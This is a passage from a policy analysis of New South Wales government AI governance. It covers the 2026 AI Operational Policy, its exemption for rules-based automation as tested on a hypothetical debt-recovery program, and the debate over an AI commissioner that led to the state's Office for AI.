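The Audit Office's findings support both Miller, who worried that nobody would assess older systems, and the department, which said the framework was meant to cover them. The Audit Office found that the rules did not require agencies to go back and assess these systems, but that current guidance expected agencies to use the framework throughout a system's life. It concluded that existing systems did need an assessment and gave agencies until 30 June 2027 to finish.

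### The AI Operational Policy

In August 2026 the government replaced its AI Ethics Policy with the AI Operational Policy. The older policy mainly set out principles, while the new one tells agencies what they must do. Gliddon (2026), in *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy*, lists the main duties:

1. The agency appoints an accountable official to oversee the policy.
2. It decides who will govern and check its AI, using existing staff and committees where it can.
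3. It registers every use of AI on a shared online platform for the AI Assessment Framework.
4. If the registration process shows that a use needs an assessment, the agency completes one.
5. If the use is high or critical risk, the agency asks the AI Review Committee for advice on reducing the risk.

The largest change is that agencies must now register every use of AI, which goes further than the register of high-risk uses that the government offered in 2024. An agency must therefore tell the rest of the government about a system even if it wrongly thinks the system is harmless. The framework had been an Excel file, and the Office for AI wanted to turn it into an online system partly so that it could see what agencies across the government were doing.

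But the platform does not seem to be a public register. Neither Gliddon nor Digital NSW's official policy page, *NSW AI Operational Policy*, mentions public access. If a risky system rejects someone's application, that person probably cannot find the system on the platform, although the Office for AI may be able to.

The policy also replaces the state's five ethics principles with the eight the Commonwealth uses, which moves the state towards the national consistency the committee wanted. One of the eight is contestability, meaning that people should be able to challenge a system that significantly affects them, but this will be difficult if they do not know about the system.

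The policy covers ordinary public servants as well as AI projects, and includes rules on acceptable use. This should help with chatbots, which the 2022 framework mostly did not cover. Councils, universities and outside suppliers do not have to follow the policy.

The rules are lighter for AI agents, which can plan a task, choose software tools and act with little supervision. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) has checklists for testing and deploying them, but agencies do not have to follow it. Agencies that use agents must still comply with the mandatory policies.

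### Would the rules catch another debt-recovery system?

Suppose an agency builds a new program to recover unpaid fines. If a fine is 60 days overdue and the debtor has no payment plan, the program orders the debtor's bank to pay. As in the Revenue NSW case, the statute says the agency *may* make such an order. The program uses no machine learning and always gives the same result for the same facts.

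The 2022 framework applied to AI projects, so the agency would first have had to decide whether its system was AI. It could reasonably have decided that it was not, a problem the Ombudsman had warned the committee about. If it had decided that the system was AI, it would have had to answer questions about irreversible harm and whether anyone could step in. Answering them might have revealed that nobody was making the decision.

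The 2026 policy is clearer but gives less protection here. It exempts standard automation that follows predefined logic and does not produce predictions or recommendations for use in decisions. Gliddon's list of exempt systems includes "deterministic rules-based processes". The agency would probably not have to register the program, assess it or show it to the AI Review Committee.

The result could change if the agency designed the program differently:

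| Design | 2022 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, and the program makes the order | Unclear, probably outside | Probably exempt |
| Fixed rules, and an official approves each order | Unclear, probably outside | Arguable, because the program may be making a recommendation |
| Machine learning predicts who will pay, and an official decides | Covered | Covered, and the agency must register it |

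The exemption probably covers the first design, which has no human in the loop. Adding a human, as in the second design, makes the system safer, but oddly it may also turn the program's output into a "recommendation" and bring the system under the policy. An agency could argue that deterministic processes are exempt in either case, so the Office for AI would need to decide.

Exempting simple programs makes sense because, without some limit, agencies would have to register every spreadsheet macro and the important entries would be hard to find. But whether a program uses fixed rules has little to do with how much harm it can do. A rule that empties a debtor's bank account is as harmful as a prediction that does the same. The Audit Office made a similar point in 2026, writing that the principles behind AI governance apply to "any program that affects people's rights, obligations or access to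 services".

An exempt system still has to comply with the statute that gives the agency its powers, and the Ombudsman can still investigate it. In the Revenue NSW case, though, the Ombudsman investigated only after the agency had taken people's money. Kaine's register would have listed all three designs, because it was to cover automated decisions whether or not they used AI.

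## What happened to the proposal for an AI commissioner?

The NSW Ombudsman handles complaints about all kinds of government decisions, and AI is a small part of that work. Some people wanted an independent office that dealt only with AI. In 2021, before the inquiry, the Australian Human Rights Commission proposed a national AI Safety Commissioner after studying technology and rights for three years. The federal Coalition government did not respond, according to Brookes in *Robodebt fallout*.

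In 2022, Victor Dominello, the minister who first asked for an AI inquiry, supported an AI commissioner for NSW. He expected government technology to fail sometimes and thought people would lose trust in it if nobody independent was there to help them. He suggested the commissioner could also be a data commissioner. He said a Labor counterpart had given the idea early support, but he did not expect it to happen before he retired.

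The James Martin Institute, a policy organisation, later proposed an Emerging Technology Commissioner as one of 15 ideas for NSW. In the second half of 2023, its researchers worked closely on the project with Ian Oppermann, then the state's chief data scientist. Oppermann did not ask the committee for a commissioner when he gave evidence in March 2024.

### A regulator or an adviser?

Stephen Blanks of the NSW Council for Civil Liberties told the committee that the state would need a commissioner "with powers to oversee, regulate and investigate" AI, according to the NSW Parliament transcript. Parliament would create the office by statute, as it had created the Information Commissioner and the Privacy Commissioner. The office would oversee government agencies and also AI in the parts of the economy that NSW regulates.

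Jeremy Buckingham, the chair, asked whether anywhere else was creating an AI commissioner. Blanks had no example ready but said the Commonwealth was considering creating one. He did not want a state office to duplicate a federal one, but he thought NSW would at least need its own office to oversee its agencies.

That argument still applies. iTnews' *Australia to establish government AI office* reports that the Commonwealth now plans an AI office to coordinate regulation, but a federal coordinator would probably have little say over how NSW Police or Revenue NSW use their systems.

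Blanks did not think a commissioner would be enough. He pointed out that both the competition regulator and the people a company misleads can take it to court, and he thought this was why the law worked. He wanted similar rights for people harmed by AI, perhaps through a tribunal so that ordinary people could afford to use them. He thought NSW privacy law was a bad precedent because it capped compensation at $40,000 and nobody had raised the cap for decades.

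He also gave the example of cameras that car makers were installing to detect when a driver is tired. Insurers might want the footage, and so might police investigating a crash. A commissioner could find out who had obtained it, but Parliament would have to decide who should be allowed to have it.

The NSW Bar Association's submission cited the Human Rights Commission's 2021 proposal for an independent AI Safety Commissioner, who would mostly have given expert advice and helped existing regulators build their technical skills. So supporters of "an AI commissioner" did not all want the same thing. Dudley-Nicholson's *An AI cop could help keep tech in check, inquiry hears* reports that the Human Rights Commissioner has since told a separate inquiry that Australia needs an AI commissioner to scrutinise both businesses and government agencies.

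The Tech Council, an industry group, did not want one part of government to make all the decisions about AI regulation. Its representative, Ben Rice, preferred a "hub-and-spoke" model, with a central body to coordinate different regulators. He said that member companies making medical devices already had to satisfy the national medicines regulator, whether or not a device used AI.

### Oppermann's warning

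Oppermann had led the panel that became the AI Review Committee. The government abolished his position at the end of 2023. When Jacqui Munro, a Liberal member, asked what the state had lost, he first warned against sending every AI project through one office. AI was already in use everywhere in government, he said, so the volume would overwhelm a central office, and agencies had to develop their own skills.

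But Oppermann also regretted losing a central group of experts. According to the transcript (NSW Parliament, 2024), the group had included a former human rights commissioner, Microsoft's regional chief technology officer, data ethicists and lawyers, and had spent a lot of time on difficult cases. The AI Review Committee still formally existed, but he no longer knew whether it was operating.

These two views are compatible. The first is a good objection to an office that must approve every project, but a much weaker objection to one that chooses which cases to investigate, as the Ombudsman does. Agencies could keep handling ordinary projects while a small expert group dealt with the hardest ones. Oppermann had hoped AI would eventually become ordinary enough for government to manage without specialists, but he told Munro the technology was moving so fast that this might never happen.

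Robert Borsak, the deputy chair, suggested instead that the Auditor-General, who already audits government agencies, make AI a regular part of those audits. Oppermann thought that this might become normal in time, but that AI still needed specialists.

The Audit Office's 2026 report was close to what Borsak had in mind, and it exposed gaps even though there was no commissioner. An auditor can show that an agency's controls are poor, but a person who has lost money because of a particular decision needs someone to take up their case, which is more like the work Blanks had in mind.

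### The meeting of 16 July 2024

The committee met to settle its report nine days before tabling it. Munro moved that the government appoint an AI Commissioner and establish an AI Commission. Cameron Murphy, a Labor member, amended both proposals, so the committee recommended a Chief AI Officer instead of a commissioner and asked the government only to "investigate" establishing an NSW Office of AI.

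Munro also moved to bring back the position of chief data scientist, but the motion was defeated by four votes to one. The committee had seven members, so at least two did not vote.

The minutes do not record why members wanted these changes, but they show that Murphy's amendments left the list of duties almost as Munro had written it. The amendments changed who would carry out the duties, whether that person would have a separate body, and how firmly the committee asked for one.

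| | Blanks's evidence | Munro's motion | The committee's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | A commissioner created by statute | An AI Commissioner | A Chief AI Officer for the state, and one in each department and agency |
| Supporting body | A statutory office | An AI Commission | The government should "investigate" an Office of AI |
| Power to investigate or penalise | Power to regulate and investigate | None stated | None stated |

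Munro's motion proposed a commissioner who would mainly have advised people and promoted good uses of AI. It did not include powers to investigate or fine anyone, so Murphy's amendments did not remove any. Even before those amendments, the motion lacked much of what Blanks wanted.

The title still mattered because a commissioner with a separate commission would have found it easier to criticise a minister in public. How much easier would have depended on who appointed the commissioner, who could dismiss them and who controlled their budget. A Chief AI Officer is an official inside the government, which may be useful when an agency needs help choosing a system but makes public criticism harder.

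Abigail Boyd complained that police had not tested a facial recognition technology for bias. Blanks's commissioner could have investigated and demanded any existing records, if it had the right powers over police. Munro's commissioner could have asked for the records and advised the police to run tests. A Chief AI Officer in the police force could have ordered the tests, if senior enough, but would have been working for the organisation that wanted to use the technology.

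The word "investigate" weakened the recommendation about the office, because the government could have complied by asking officials to study the idea and then deciding against it.

### Munro's public case

Munro made the argument to the general public in *NSW must appoint a dedicated AI Commissioner*. The article is undated, but it describes ChatGPT as just over 18 months old, so she probably wrote it in June or July 2024. It is unclear whether this was before or after the committee's vote. She complained that the government was adding to the many "digital officer" roles in departments and agencies, which sounds like a reply to Murphy's Chief AI Officers but may refer to earlier appointments.

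She wanted a well-known public leader who would do research, bring companies together, help small businesses and train public servants. The commissioner would also run public education campaigns. (This is a little odd, because Munro had tried to delete the committee's recommendation for a campaign, unless she wanted the commissioner to run it instead.)

Munro wanted one person to lead this work because AI is not a single industry and will affect every part of life. She adopted DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman's idea that AI is hard to contain because it has very unequal effects, changes extremely fast, has almost unlimited uses and is becoming more autonomous. No existing minister or regulator is responsible for all of that. She also thought abolishing the chief data scientist's job had been short-sighted, because Oppermann's work had become a model for the Commonwealth.

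Her evidence about public opinion is less convincing. She cited a 2024 survey in which 52 per cent of Australians rejected AI and 15 per cent embraced it, and argued that this scepticism left them more exposed to cyber-attacks and misinformation. The survey may show that people need persuading, but not that sceptics are easier to fool, since someone who distrusts AI might be quicker to doubt a fabricated video.

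One of her examples was Revenue NSW, which she praised for using AI since 2018 to identify vulnerable people who might be unable to pay their fines. In 2018 and 2019 the same agency was running its unlawful debt-recovery system. A commissioner who could promote the first system but not investigate the second would have done little for the debtors subject to unlawful recovery.

### The government sets up an Office for AI

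The government agreed in principle in October 2024 to investigate an Office of AI. It was less willing to appoint Chief AI Officers because it preferred to let agencies be flexible about who was accountable for AI. It cited the Commonwealth's "accountable officials" as its model.

The case for flexibility is sensible. A large health department and a small agency with one chatbot probably do not need the same senior appointment, and an existing executive may know more about the agency's work than a newly hired AI specialist. But an executive with several other jobs may give AI little attention.

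In September 2025 the government went further than it had promised and created the office. InnovationAus' *NSW government sets up centralised AI office* linked this to the in-principle agreement. The committee had asked for the office only tentatively. It had been firmer about the Chief AI Officers, but the state does not appear to have appointed one.

The Office for AI is part of Digital NSW. It sets standards, advises agencies, trains public servants and supports the AI Review Committee, but does not run agencies' AI systems. The NSW Government gave it an initial term of two years because the technology was changing quickly.

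The office received no new money. The minister, Jihad Dib, said it would operate "within existing resources", and his department confirmed that Digital NSW's budget would pay for it. The first director was Daniel Roelink, who had run digital strategy and investment at Digital NSW and had given evidence to the inquiry. He was looking for 13 more staff in late October 2025, according to iTnews' *NSW Office for AI appoints its first director*.

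Roelink reports to Laura Christie, the government's chief information and digital officer, who was also a witness, according to iTnews' *NSW government unveils new Office for AI*. Two of the officials the committee questioned are therefore now among those responsible for carrying out its ideas. They know the rules and their history well but are not outsiders.

South Australia's Office for AI, by contrast, comes under the treasury department and can fund AI projects in other agencies. The state pledged $28 million in its 2025–26 budget for a program to test whether AI could cut costs and improve services, and planned a director and four staff, according to iTnews' *SA gov establishes 'Office for AI'*. NSW planned a larger team with no special funding, and neither office is an independent watchdog.

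The NSW office has two jobs that may conflict. Digital NSW's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists both setting guardrails and accelerating the safe adoption of AI among the office's priorities. A minister who wants faster services may be disappointed when the office tells an agency to wait. Munro's commissioner would have had a similar problem, since she wanted the commissioner to promote AI and protect people from it, but a separate commission might have found it easier to say no.

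The government has done more to address Oppermann's concern about the missing experts. When it created the office, it also made Edward Santow the first independent chair of the AI Review Committee and appointed seven new members. The new members include the chief privacy officer of an insurance group, a director of Amnesty International Australia and an assistant police commissioner. But the committee still only advises agencies, and people cannot complain to it about a decision.

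### Accountable officials and Chief AI Officers

The AI Operational Policy requires each NSW agency to appoint an accountable official, who is also the agency's point of contact with the Office for AI, as Gliddon reported. Agencies can give the job to an existing executive, which keeps much of the flexibility the government wanted.

The title "accountable official" may overstate the role. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountable officials*, the Commonwealth version that NSW used as a model, requires these officials to carry out AI policy, report new high-risk uses and take part in coordination across government. The policy does not make them responsible for the AI systems themselves, although an agency may add to their duties. If a Commonwealth system wrongly cuts off someone's payment, the accountable official may have done everything the standard requires, and someone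 else has to answer for the decision.

The Commonwealth then told its agencies to appoint Chief AI Officers by mid-2026, adding the kind of role that NSW had avoided. The Department of Finance's *Establishing Chief AI Officers for the APS* explains that accountable officials handle governance, while Chief AI Officers look for opportunities and change how people work. It says agencies should choose an existing senior leader as Chief AI Officer and, where possible, give the two roles to different people.

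GovAI's *A new leadership role for a new era of public service* lists more than 100 Commonwealth agencies that have appointed a chief AI officer, including the tax office, the federal police and the Human Rights Commission.

NSW therefore followed only the first half of what became a two-part model. This weakens its argument that accountable officials could replace Chief AI Officers, since the Commonwealth now wants both. But the Commonwealth created its Chief AI Officers mainly to spread the use of AI, so not having them does not mean that NSW lacks a safeguard the Commonwealth has. An agency worried about a biased system would probably get more help from a good accountable official, or from someone outside the agency with the power to inspect it.

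### The 2027 election

NSW is due to hold its next election in March 2027, and the Office for AI's two-year term ends about six months later. Whoever wins will have to decide whether to keep the office, close it or turn it into a more independent body.

The Liberals and Nationals have concentrated on jobs. In July 2026 the opposition leader, Kellie Sloane, promised a law to keep people in key public sector jobs, with AI supporting frontline workers instead of replacing them, according to the Hawkesbury Gazette's *NSW Liberals Promise AI Won't Replace Frontline Workers* (2026). Such a law could stop a government from replacing nurses with software, but it would not necessarily make anyone responsible for investigating the software nurses use. It is unclear whether a Coalition government would also create the commissioner that Dominello and Munro wanted.
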